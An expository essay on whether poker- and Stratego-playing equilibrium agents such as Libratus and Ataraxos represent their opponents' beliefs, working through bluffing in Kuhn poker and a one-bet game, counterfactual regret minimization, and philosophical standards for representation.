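# Do equilibrium-solving game agents represent what their opponents believe?

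## What would count as representing an opponent's beliefs?

An equilibrium-solving game agent is a program that plays a competitive game by approximating a strategy that no opponent can exploit, even by knowing it. Researchers have built such agents mostly for games in which each player knows something the other does not, such as their own cards in poker or the identities of their own forty pieces in Stratego, a board game resembling military chess. Good play in both games includes bluffing, which people usually explain in terms of belief, as an attempt to make the opponent believe that, for example, a weak hand is strong. Whether anything inside a program that bluffs stands for what its opponent believes is a separate question.

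The programs play well. In 2017 Libratus, the poker program that Brown and Sandholm present in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that their Stratego program, Ataraxos, won fifteen games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. A simpler training method is sometimes enough. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play a strategy game with hidden information by having it play against itself, with rewards based only on winning or losing. The resulting agent beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

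"Bluffing is not really programmed in," one of Libratus's developers told Fortune (2017); the solving algorithm produces a strategy that includes bluffs. Tuomas Sandholm, quoted in Communications of the ACM, thinks people are wrong to see psychology here, and calls bluffing "a mathematical phenomenon that automatically emerges in the output of these algorithms". In the same article, Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta admits that poker "feels deeply psychological", although the most successful programs for no-limit hold'em do not explicitly model their opponents. These programs may contain nothing about anybody's beliefs, or their mathematics may contain beliefs under another name. Deciding between these readings requires some game theory and careful use of the words "belief" and "represent".

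### The vocabulary of hidden-information games

Kuhn poker is small enough to illustrate all the terms. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a pack of jack, queen and king. The first player checks or bets a chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets. If both players check, they compare cards. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls.

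*Hidden information* is information that one player has and another lacks, such as a player's own card in Kuhn poker. An *information set* contains all the positions that a player cannot distinguish given what it has seen. For example, when the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, its information set contains two positions, one where the first player has the jack and one where the first player has the king. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts twelve information sets in Kuhn poker, six for each player. A strategy must prescribe the same behaviour at every position in an information set, because the player cannot tell which one it is in.

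That behaviour may be random. A *mixed strategy* leaves the choice of action to chance, with fixed probabilities: bet the jack one time in five, say, and otherwise check it. (Strictly, game theorists call this a behavioural strategy and keep "mixed" for a single random choice, before play, among complete plans. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent for players who forget nothing they have seen or done, so the looser usage does no harm here.)

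A game is *two-player zero-sum* when one player's winnings are always the other's losses, as in poker between two people with no fee to the house. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is also a *maximin strategy*, one with the best guaranteed payoff whatever the opponent does. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand at equilibrium, so the second player can secure that average gain without knowing anything about the first.

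A strategy's *exploitability* is how far it falls short of this guarantee against the opponent best suited to beat it. Suppose that the first player bets every king, checks everything else, folds the jack to any bet and calls with the queen two times in three. The best opponent against this strategy wins 1/9 of a chip per hand. The equilibrium loss is 1/18, so her exploitability is 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18 of a chip per hand.

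The guarantee explains how a program can play expertly without an *opponent model*, an estimate of how a particular opponent plays. Bowling says in Communications of the ACM, "If they make mistakes, then what do I care?" Sandholm concedes there that a program that ignores its opponent's weaknesses wins less from a weak opponent than it might. But with three players, Bowling adds, it becomes important to understand what the others are after.

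But the guarantee concerns what a player needs to know about its opponent once it has the strategy. Beliefs may still be part of the computation that produces the strategy, and there is some reason to expect that they are. As Sokota and colleagues point out, the value of a decision under hidden information depends on what the players would have done if their hidden information had been different, because this affects the probability of every hidden fact. For example, a bet with the king is worth more if the same player sometimes bets with the jack.

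### Beliefs about what?

The phrase "modelling the opponent" covers three different kinds of belief. A *state belief* is a probability distribution over hidden facts of the game, such as "She holds the king with probability three quarters." A *strategy belief* is a belief about how another player chooses actions, such as "She bets every king and one jack in three." Epistemic game theorists, who study what players know and believe, call this a conjecture. A *second-order belief* is a representation of what another player believes, such as "She thinks I probably hold the jack."

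These depend on one another, which is perhaps why people confuse them. Take again the second player who holds the queen and faces a bet. Before the bet, the jack and the king were equally likely. If the first player bets every king and one jack in three, Bayes' rule gives

P(king | bet) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ⅓ × ½) = ¾.

The probability would be 1 if the first player never bet the jack and ½ if they always bet it. The cards and the bet are the same in all three cases, so the state belief changes only because the strategy belief does.

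A program can get its belief about an opponent's strategy by assumption. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) describe ReBeL, a program that calculates card probabilities in this way. It takes every player's strategy to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They acknowledge that real games differ from this assumption, because a human opponent does not announce a strategy and the program therefore does not know the true odds on that opponent's cards.

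Representing second-order beliefs requires more. Suppose that the first player checks and the second player bets. What the first player now believes about the second player's card depends on how often she expects the second player to bluff. This expectation is a strategy belief, and it may be mistaken. To represent what she believes, the second player would need some estimate of that expectation, and knowing her card and betting habits would not be enough to provide one. Communications of the ACM similarly explains that poker is difficult because a player must infer hidden cards from actions that are themselves "guided by their assessment of your hidden knowledge, and so on". This nesting of beliefs is called the belief hierarchy, which Garrido-Merchán translates for machine-learning readers as nested opponent models.

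Ataraxos has a component called a belief network. It estimates which piece the opponent has on each square they occupy. This is a state belief, and quite a sophisticated one given that Stratego allows more than 10³³ arrangements of the pieces. Despite its name, the network does not estimate what the opponent believes Ataraxos's own pieces to be.

### Where a belief might sit

A program might represent an opponent's beliefs in the training process that produces its strategy, in the finished strategy, or in the search that some programs run during play to refine their next move. The same program can represent them in one of these places but not in another.

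In the simplest case, a finished strategy is a table with a row for each information set and a probability for each action. In Kuhn poker, one row might be "jack, no action yet: bet 0.2, check 0.8". The table contains no probabilities about the opponent, but the training calculation that produced the 0.2 may have relied heavily on the chance that the opponent holds a queen and the chance that they would fold it.

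In Ataraxos, the explicit state belief belongs to the search, which uses a belief network separate from the main network. The main network proposes moves, predicts who will win and improves by playing against itself. Sokota and colleagues then train the belief network on games that the final version of the main network plays against itself, checking its guesses against the true identity of every piece. During a real game, the search draws possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network, plays out candidate moves under each arrangement and uses the results to adjust the choice of move. When Ataraxos sets out its own forty pieces, however, it runs no search and draws the arrangement directly from a separate setup network. Whether the main network also has an unlabelled state belief is a separate question.

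Libratus was updated during its match as well as before it. It began with a blueprint strategy, and a solver worked out parts of the game in more detail as they arose. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, an algorithm looked each evening for the holes in Libratus's strategy that the professionals had found and exploited, and a supercomputer patched the top three overnight. The opponents' behaviour therefore affected which of its own weaknesses Libratus repaired first. Sandholm contrasts this with earlier uses of learning in poker, which aimed to exploit the opponent. A program can respond to opponents in this way without representing what they believe. ReBeL, by contrast, runs its search during training as well as in play, so any beliefs in the search also shape what its networks learn.

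### Three standards for "represents"

Even if we settle which content we mean and where to look for it, we still need to say what would count as finding it. Philosophers have long disagreed about this.

The strictest standard requires an *explicit variable*, an item in the system that has the content in question and that the system uses when it acts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a view of this kind about human thought. He argued that to believe something is to have a mental representation that means it and that plays the right role in reasoning and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The standard is fairly easy to apply to programs. A distribution that a program stored but never used would fail it, while Ataraxos's belief network meets it for state beliefs,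 since its output is a distribution over hidden pieces and the search uses that output.

The first standard is too strict for neural networks for some purposes, because nobody labels the quantities inside them. A second standard therefore requires *used information*, meaning content that an investigator can decode from the network's internal activity and that the network relies on in choosing actions. Garrido-Merchán describes how this might arise in a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. That state may come to approximate the probabilities of some unknown feature of the network's situation, which another design would estimate with a separate component. This account is a theoretical interpretation of what training does and includes no measurements of any particular network.

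Both halves of the standard matter. A network for Kuhn poker receives the player's card and the betting record, which, together with the strategies, determine the odds on the opponent's card. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore read the betting record from the network's activity and calculate the odds itself. Its success wouldn't show that the network had calculated them, so we would also want to know whether altering the supposed belief changes the betting.

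The most permissive standard is Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what they make reasonable. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains that a system counts as an intentional system if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour successfully and more efficiently than any other method. Good chess computers meet this test, regardless of whether they "really" have beliefs.

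Dennett used a chess program to argue against Fodor in *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought* (1977), a review that later appeared as "A Cure for the Common Code?". He recalls a programmer's criticism of a rival's program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful because an opponent who accepts it can plan on chasing the queen around the board. But although the program represents other things explicitly, nothing in it means anything like "I should get my queen out early".

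The attribution thus meets the intentional-stance standard but fails the explicit-variable standard. We can't tell whether it meets the used-information standard until we know more about the program. Suppose the program scored positions by adding many points for each square the queen attacks. The queen would come out early, and an engineer could trace the habit to those points. But the engineer would have found only information about attacked squares, not about when a queen should move.

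Fodor replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we must distinguish representations from the rules by which a system handles them. The chess program represents positions on the board. It never looks up a rule about queens, so we have no reason to expect it to represent one, even if the rule is in some sense built into how the program works. This seems right to me, if incomplete, and it also applies to poker.

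A tendency to bluff can be implicit in a table of probabilities, just as the tendency to bring the queen out early is implicit in the chess program. But if a search uses a distribution over the opponent's cards at every turn, that distribution is a representation on any account.

Suppose a player loses a pot to a bluff and says of the program, "it thought I would fold". The explicit-variable standard requires an estimate of how likely that player was to fold, and a table of action probabilities doesn't contain one. Even the intentional stance supports this remark less than it supported the one about the queen. Someone who bluffs because he expects a fold will stop once his opponent starts calling everything, but a program with a fixed equilibrium strategy will keep betting the same weak hands at the same rate. Niemeijer knew before his match that Ataraxos would likewise not adapt to his play.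 We can better predict such a program over many hands by knowing how often it bluffs than by attributing to it a belief about what its opponent will do.

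## Where do beliefs enter an equilibrium bluff?

The fixed rate at which an equilibrium strategy bluffs is calculated. In a game even smaller than Kuhn poker, the calculation is short enough to search line by line for beliefs. In this *one-bet game*, a bettor and a caller each put in one chip. The bettor receives a king or a jack with equal probability, and the caller always holds the queen. The bettor can check, after which the players compare cards, or bet one more chip. If the bettor bets, the caller either folds and loses his chip, or calls by adding a second chip, and the players compare cards. A bluff is a bet with the jack, which wins only if the caller folds.

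The bettor always knows both cards, so the only uncertain belief about the cards is the caller's belief about whether a bet was made with a king or a jack.

### Solving the game with the caller's belief

Folding costs the caller one chip. Calling wins him two chips if the bettor has the jack and loses him two if she has the king. If he gives the jack a probability of p after seeing a bet, calling earns him on average

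2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

When p = ¼, this equals the −1 from folding, so he does equally well either way. He should call if he thinks a bluff is more likely than that and fold if he thinks it is less likely.

The bettor should always bet the king, because checking it wins one chip and betting it wins one or two. Suppose that she bets the jack with probability b. Bayes' rule then gives

P(jack | bet) = (b × ½) / (½ + b × ½) = b / (1 + b),

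which is ¼ when b = ⅓. No other rate can be part of an equilibrium. If she bluffed less often, the caller would do best to fold every time, and she would then gain by bluffing with every jack. If she bluffed more often, he would do best to call every time, and she would gain by never bluffing.

The caller's rate must make betting the jack earn the same as checking it. Checking loses one chip. If the caller calls with probability c, betting earns (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c chips on average, which equals −1 when c = ⅔. At equilibrium, the bettor always bets with the king and bets with the jack one time in three, and the caller calls with the queen two times in three.

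This looks very much like reasoning about another mind. The bluffing rate came from a condition on what the caller believes. The bettor's own interests would not have determined it, because against a caller who calls two times in three, she loses an average of one chip with the jack however often she bluffs. It would be natural to conclude that she bluffs one third of the time because she has a second-order belief that the caller gives the jack a probability of one quarter.

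### Solving it without beliefs

The bettor can instead ask what each bluffing rate earns her in the worst case. She still bets every king, since that never earns less than checking. If the caller always calls, her average winnings are

½ × 2 + ½ × [−2b − (1 − b)] = (1 − b) / 2.

If he always folds, they are

½ × 1 + ½ × [b − (1 − b)] = b.

A caller who sometimes calls and sometimes folds gives her an average of these two amounts, so she is guaranteed at least the smaller one. Bluffing more often lowers the first amount and raises the second, so her guarantee is largest when the two are equal. This happens at b = ⅓, where both are one third of a chip.

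| Bluffing rate with the jack | Winnings if he always calls | Winnings if he always folds | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This derivation uses neither p nor Bayes' rule, and it gives the same bluffing rate. It also shows something that the first derivation left obscure. When b = ⅓, a caller who calls with any probability c gives the bettor

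c × ⅓ + (1 − c) × ⅓ = ⅓.

She earns a third of a chip per hand whatever the caller does, so his beliefs don't affect her earnings. He may fold because he is sure she never bluffs, call because he is sure she always does, or toss a coin with no opinion about her. Even a caller who knows she bluffs one time in three can't use that knowledge to lose less.

The calculation does depend on what the caller can see. It uses the same c for the king and the jack because he cannot tell them apart when he decides. If he could see her card, he would fold to every king and call every bluff, and her average would fall from a gain of 1/3 to a loss of 1/6. But this dependence concerns his information set, which the rules of the game determine, rather than what he concludes from the bet, which is up to him.

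### Kuhn poker and larger games

In larger two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value, which is the average payoff when both sides play equilibrium strategies. A player using one can earn more than this on average if the opponent makes bad moves. This is already true for the caller in the one-bet game. Calling two times in three limits his average loss to one third, but he breaks even against a bettor who foolishly checks every king.

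Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, noted that people generally thought psychological matters such as bluffing put poker beyond mathematics. He then calculated how often to bluff. In his game, the second player has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, he bets every king and one jack in three, and after a bet, he calls with every king and one queen in three. The first player has many equilibrium strategies. She may bet the king as often as she likes, provided that she bets the jack a third as often, checks every queen, and then calls a bet with probability 1/3 plus her probability of betting a jack. All of these strategies lose an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand at equilibrium, including the one in which she never bets first and so never bluffs.

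The two games have the same bluffing rate, and a bluff also has the same two-thirds chance of being called in each. In Kuhn poker, a first player who bluffs with the jack faces a king half the time and a queen half the time. The second player always calls with a king and calls with a third of his queens, so the overall chance of a call is ½ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔.

Kuhn also varied the stakes. With an ante of a and a bet of s, the second player bluffs with a fraction s/(2a + s) of his jacks, as long as the bet is less than twice the ante. The same formula holds in the one-bet game. The player bluffs more often when the bet is larger because a caller must risk more to catch a bluff. The formula includes nothing about the opponent's character.

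Kuhn poker also illustrates the words "at least". Suppose that the first player always checks the jack and then calls if the second player bets. An opponent playing the equilibrium strategy bets against her jack only with the king, so she loses two chips by calling instead of one by folding. She holds the jack against the king in one deal out of six, so her average loss rises from 1/18 to 2/9 of a chip per deal.

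An equilibrium player who takes turns in both seats can't have a negative expected average, but it may be zero. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (Goykhman, 2018) slightly overstates this guarantee when it says the player can expect a positive average against anyone who departs from equilibrium. In the one-bet game, a caller who folds every time has departed from equilibrium and loses nothing by it.

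### What is the bluffing rate a rate of?

Game theorists agree that a player holding the jack should bet one time in three but disagree about what this fraction describes. Traditionally, it is read as an instruction to randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces a defence of this view to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that randomising hides a player's choice from the opponent. Together with von Neumann's maximin reasoning, this defence makes the bluffing rate a property of the bettor's behaviour. She adopts the rate for the minimum payoff it guarantees and needs no opinion about how likely the caller is to fold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* point out that rules of this kind give recommendations even to people with no probabilistic beliefs.

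A player doesn't always need to randomize to keep an opponent uncertain. Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's model of poker, in which the first player bets with high and low hands and checks with those in between. Each hand determines the action, so the opponent is uncertain only because he can't see the hand.

John Harsanyi extended this idea in 1973 to games where the cards don't provide enough variety. Suppose the bettor's enjoyment of risk varies slightly from day to day, and she bluffs with the jack only on the third of days when she enjoys risk most. She never randomises, but a caller who can't see her mood faces the same odds as before. On another reading, the fraction describes a population in which a third of bettors always bluff with the jack and the rest never do.

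*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) goes further and treats a player's mixed strategy as the other player's belief about what she will do. On this reading, the bettor has a definite plan for her jacks. The fraction ⅓ is the caller's conjecture, or strategy belief, about that plan, and ⅔ is the bettor's conjecture about whether he will call.

They prove that, with two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture. "Knows" here means assigning probability one, and a "rational" player does what is best given their beliefs. To see why this holds in the one-bet game, suppose the caller thinks the bettor may or may not bluff with a jack. He knows that she is rational and what she expects of him, so bluffing and not bluffing must be equally good for her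 given that expectation, which is possible only if she expects him to call two times in three. If she thinks he may call or fold, the same argument shows that he must expect her to bluff with a jack one time in three.

These conditions include full second-order beliefs, because the bettor has to know what the caller believes about her. Aumann and Brandenburger acknowledge that this is a lot to know, and give an example of how it might happen. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain and knows what they show, so she knows what he expects of her. He may not know that she knows this, and the theorem for two players doesn't require it. For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs, and that the conjectures are common knowledge.

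Some doubts about this approach come from within the field. *Epistemic Game Theory*, a handbook chapter, says the assumptions behind equilibrium are "often very strong and hard to view as a justification", and suggests that theories of learning may justify Nash equilibrium better. Some writers on poker, such as Goykhman, instead assume that everyone's rationality is common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption is neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium play.

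In practice, a program also needs a bluffing rate for its own play, which it can get from the guarantee but not from the conjectures. As the first derivation showed, a bettor who expects a call two times in three has no reason to bluff at any particular rate. She could bluff with every jack without contradicting any of the beliefs in the theorem, and in a single hand against a caller who does call two times in three, this would not lower her average winnings. Over the 120,000 hands of Libratus's match, however, an attentive opponent would notice and start calling every bet, and in the one-bet game her average winnings would then fall from one third to zero.

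### Beliefs as part of the solution

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, gave beliefs a more formal role. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's plan must be a best response to the opponent's plan, but it can still include poor replies to moves the opponent never makes. Kreps and Wilson required every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. To choose optimally, a player who can't distinguish two positions needs to know how likely each one is, so a sequential equilibrium must specify these probabilities, the player's beliefs, for every information set.

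The economist Bonanno defines a *sequential equilibrium* as a strategy for each player paired with a system of beliefs, which assigns a probability to each position in every information set. The strategies have to be optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs have to be consistent with the strategies.

In the one-bet game, the system of beliefs has one uncertain entry, which gives the jack a probability of one quarter after a bet. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that at every point equilibrium play reaches, the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. Anyone who has the strategies can therefore calculate this entry, so it adds no information about the game.

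Bayes' rule does not determine a belief after a move that should never happen. If the first player in Kuhn poker has a strategy of never betting first but bets anyway, her opponent, holding the queen, would have to divide zero by zero to calculate how likely she is to hold each remaining card. The game theorist Milchtaich writes that the usual remedy is to specify the missing belief as part of the solution.

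In this case the second player, holding the queen, must again believe that the first player has the jack with probability one quarter. For her strategy to be an equilibrium, he must call exactly one such bet in three. If he called less often, she would gain by betting jacks, and if he called more often, she would gain by betting kings. He is willing to mix calling and folding only if he holds the one-quarter belief. The consistency condition permits this belief because we can suppose that the first player sometimes bets by mistake, three times as often with the king as with the jack, and keep that ratio as the mistakes become ever rarer.

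The stricter requirement can rule out a solution. Norman shows that Newman's earlier solution of a poker model with many possible bets is not a sequential equilibrium, but that a modified version with randomised bluffs is. So beliefs at unreached positions can affect which strategies a theorist accepts.

These are still a particular player's beliefs about the position. In the definition on MIT OpenCourseWare, the probabilities at an information set are the beliefs of the player who moves there, so the one quarter is the caller's. The bettor knows both cards, so her own beliefs are certainties. The solution has no separate entry for what she thinks the caller believes.

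### Does the bettor need to believe any of this?

A bettor could play the equilibrium strategy by following written instructions, "King: bet. Jack: roll a die, bet on a one or a two, otherwise check," without knowing the reasons for them. She would earn a third of a chip per hand, like any other bettor who uses the strategy. The person who wrote the instructions may have worked through the caller's beliefs, or may have compared (1 − b)/2 with b.

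The epistemic theory does not rule her out. Aumann and Brandenburger present their conditions as sufficient and accept that players may "blunder" into equilibrium without knowing much of anything. They describe their models of belief as a language for the analyst, and doubt that the players need to concern themselves with it. They also show that, for any Nash equilibrium, one can construct beliefs that meet their conditions. Being able to describe a program's equilibrium strategy in terms of beliefs is therefore no evidence that the program has those beliefs.

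The objection that the second derivation only hides the caller's belief has some merit, because the two derivations solve the same equation. After a bet, calling rather than folding gains the caller 4p − 1 on average. Replacing p with b/(1 + b) and multiplying by the probability of a bet, (1 + b)/2, turns this into (3b − 1)/2. In the second derivation, the bettor wins b − (1 − b)/2 more when the caller folds than when he calls, which is also (3b − 1)/2. Both derivations set this quantity to zero.

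The two derivations differ in a single division. The second uses the probability that the bettor has the king and bets, ½, and the probability that she has the jack and bets, b/2. Dividing the latter by their sum would give the caller's belief that she has the jack. The derivation reaches its answer without this step, so it uses probabilities that describe the deal and the bettor's own play but never computes the caller's belief.

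Even in the first derivation, which does combine them, p is the belief of an *informed observer*, an imagined Bayesian who sees the public moves and knows the players' strategies. A real caller who has never seen this bettor bluff may give the jack a probability of zero and fold to every bet, but p would still be one quarter. A bettor who knew this caller's actual belief could bluff with every jack and win one chip per hand, three times the equilibrium amount, but neither derivation has a variable for that belief.

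## What does counterfactual regret minimization compute and store?

The one-bet game took a single equation to solve by hand, but poker as people play it has far too many information sets for that, so programs usually find their bluffing rates by trial and correction. The standard method is *counterfactual regret minimization*, or CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A program running CFR plays against itself, calculates after each round how much better each player would have done by acting differently, and shifts both strategies toward the actions that would have done better. If the program uses beliefs about beliefs, they should appear in those calculations.

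### Regret and regret matching

The *regret* for an action is how much more a player would have earned by taking it than by following the strategy they actually used. Suppose the bettor bets half her jacks and the caller calls half the time. Betting a jack earns her −½ chip on average and checking earns −1, so her mixture earns −¾. Her regret is ¼ for betting and −¼ for checking. An action's *cumulative regret* is the sum of its regrets over all the rounds so far.

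*Regret matching* turns these totals into the next round's strategy. The player chooses only among actions with positive cumulative regret, each with probability proportional to that regret. Totals of 3, 1 and −2, for example, give probabilities of ¾, ¼ and 0. If no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

*Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (Waugh, Morrill and colleagues, 2015) credits Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell with proving that the average regret of a player who uses this simple rule shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. The proof assumes nothing about the opponent's reasons, so it holds even if the opponent isn't trying to win.

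Applying regret matching to complete plans for a whole game is impractical because there are too many plans. Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, has 288 information sets and more than 10⁸⁶ plans that fix one action at each of them. Zinkevich and colleagues instead keep a separate regret total for each action at each information set. They prove that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the largest regret at each information set, with negative values counted as zero. A program can therefore reduce regret for the whole game by running regret matching independently at each information set.

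### Counterfactual value

At an information set, the player doesn't know which position they are in, so the program has to weight the positions. The *reach probability* of a position is the probability that chance and the players' choices lead there. It is a product with one factor for chance and one for each player. CFR leaves out the factor belonging to the player whose strategy it is updating. For player i at information set I, the *counterfactual value* of an action a is

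v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) × u(h, a),

where the sum runs over the positions h in I. Here π₋ᵢ(h) is the reach probability from chance and the opponent alone, and u(h, a) is player i's average payoff from taking a at h if both players then follow their current strategies. The regret for a in that round is v(I, a) minus the average of these values under player i's current strategy.

The value is "counterfactual" because it describes what would happen if the player had deliberately played to reach I. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if the player's own factor were included, information sets that the player currently avoids would receive almost no updates, and the program could never learn that avoiding them was a mistake.

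### Two rounds of the one-bet game

In this example, both players start by choosing each action half the time, and they update simultaneously, each against the other's current strategy. The table gives the counterfactual values and regrets in chips.

| Card and action | Value, round 1 | Regret, round 1 | Value, round 2 | Regret, round 2 | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack: bet | −0.25 | 0.125 | −1 | 0 | 0.125 |
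| Jack: check | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| King: bet | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| King: check | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| Queen: call | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Queen: fold | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1.25 |

The jack's values in round 1 are the −½ and −1 from before, each multiplied by ½, the probability of being dealt the jack. The caller's information set contains two positions, one where the bettor holds the king and one where the bettor holds the jack, each with weight ½ × ½ = ¼. Calling loses two chips to the king and wins two from the jack, so its value is zero. Folding loses one chip in either position, so its value is −½.

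After this round, betting is the only action with positive regret for the jack, and calling is the only one for the queen. In round 2, the bettor therefore bluffs with every jack and the caller calls every bet, so each bluff loses two chips. The jack's cumulative regrets become 0.125 for betting and 0.375 for checking, so in round 3 the bettor bluffs with probability 0.125/(0.125 + 0.375) = ¼.

That is close to the equilibrium rate of ⅓, but only by coincidence. She doesn't bluff at all from round 4 to round 9. The caller keeps calling through round 6, calls 40% of the time in round 7, and folds every time in rounds 8 and 9. By round 10 his folding has made bluffing attractive again, and she bluffs with more than half her jacks. The averages are much steadier. Over the first nine rounds, she bluffs with 19% of her jacks and he calls 66% of her bets, compared with equilibrium rates of 33%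 and 67%.

### Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

The guarantee for CFR concerns this *average strategy*, not the latest one. The average at each information set gives more weight to rounds in which the player's own earlier choices made that information set more likely. In the one-bet game nobody has an earlier choice, so it is an ordinary average. Zinkevich and colleagues state that in a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret over the whole game is less than ε, the average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing their own strategy alone.

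The two rounds above show why. The bettor won an average of 0.125 chips per hand. Had she bet every king and checked every jack, she would have won 0.375, so her average regret is 0.25. The caller lost 0.125 per hand and would have broken even by always calling, so his average regret is 0.125. When we add the two regrets, the players' actual payoffs cancel because his loss is her gain. The sum is therefore the most she could win against his average strategy, 0.375, plus the most he could win against hers, which is zero. Neither player could gain more than this total of 0.375 by abandoning their average strategy, and the total shrinks as the regrets do.

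Zinkevich and colleagues also show that average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. For the bettor in our game, their formula guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 chips after 1.28 million rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and convergence is often faster in practice.

The argument depends on the payoffs cancelling, and with three players they need not cancel. Gibson (2013) notes in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that the average strategies then need not approximate an equilibrium. He nevertheless used CFR to build the program that won the three-player events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. He partly explains this by noting that, under certain conditions, CFR stops using actions that would always do worse than some alternative if opponents also avoided such mistakes.

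Researchers would like the latest strategy to converge too, because a program could then do without the average. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) reports that the latest strategy of a popular variant, regret matching⁺, fails to converge even on a game with three actions per player. It also proves that the latest strategy of a newer variant converges on every zero-sum game that can be written as a table of payoffs.

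### The state belief in the weights

In round 3, the bettor bets every king and a quarter of her jacks. The caller's update then weights the king by ½ and the jack by ½ × ¼ = ⅛. Dividing each weight by their sum, ⅝, gives probabilities of ⅘ and ⅕. These are exactly what Bayes' rule gives for her card after a bet. In general,

P(h | I) = π₋ᵢ(h) / Σ π₋ᵢ(h′),

where the sum covers every position h′ in the information set. The weights omit the caller's own contribution to reaching each position, but this does not distort the probabilities. As Gibson explains, a player who forgets nothing must have made the same earlier choices at every position in an information set. Their own factor is therefore the same throughout and would cancel in the division.

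The weights affect the choice as a belief would. In round 3, calling has a value of −0.75 and folding −0.625. Dividing by ⅝ turns these into −1.2 and −1, the payoffs for a caller who gives the jack a probability of one fifth. Calling is justified only if that probability is at least one quarter, so folding is better.

CFR can be implemented with or without computing the probabilities themselves. Zinkevich and colleagues divide by the total weight when they define a player's expected payoff at an information set, then multiply by the same total when they define regret. The two operations cancel, so a program can skip both. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) calls this total the "Bayes normalizing constant" and shows that dividing by it turns counterfactual values into the ordinary values used in reinforcement learning, which are averages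 given that the player has actually reached the information set. The ratio between the weights is the same either way, and it is all the caller needs to know the odds. I would therefore count the weights as an explicit state belief, although the program replaces them in every round.

A faster version of the algorithm doesn't contain even this much. In their poker experiments, Zinkevich and colleagues had the program draw one deal per round and update only the information sets possible under that deal. In the one-bet game, the program would deal either a king or a jack and update the caller's regrets using that card alone. Starting from uniform play, a king changes the regret for calling by −0.25 and a jack changes it by +0.75, which average to the +0.25 in the table. The program knows both players' cards in every round, and no single round compares the king with the jack. The correct odds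 affect the caller's regrets only over many rounds, through how often the program makes each kind of update.

So two implementations of the same algorithm can both approach equilibrium even though only one meets the explicit-variable standard for state beliefs.

Their poker program also used a cruder estimate of the hidden cards. To make the game small enough to solve, they grouped similar hands into "buckets" by the expected square of the probability of winning, given only the cards the player had seen. This measure ignores the betting, so under it an opponent who has raised three times is as likely to have a weak hand as one who has only called. The reach weights account for the betting after the hands are grouped.

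### What one player's update takes from the other

The caller's probability of one fifth appears only in the caller's update. The update for the jack uses only the chance of being dealt it, the payoffs, and how often the caller calls. For games with a single simultaneous move, *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) gives a player's values as their own payoff matrix multiplied by the opponent's strategy, with no term for what the opponent believes.

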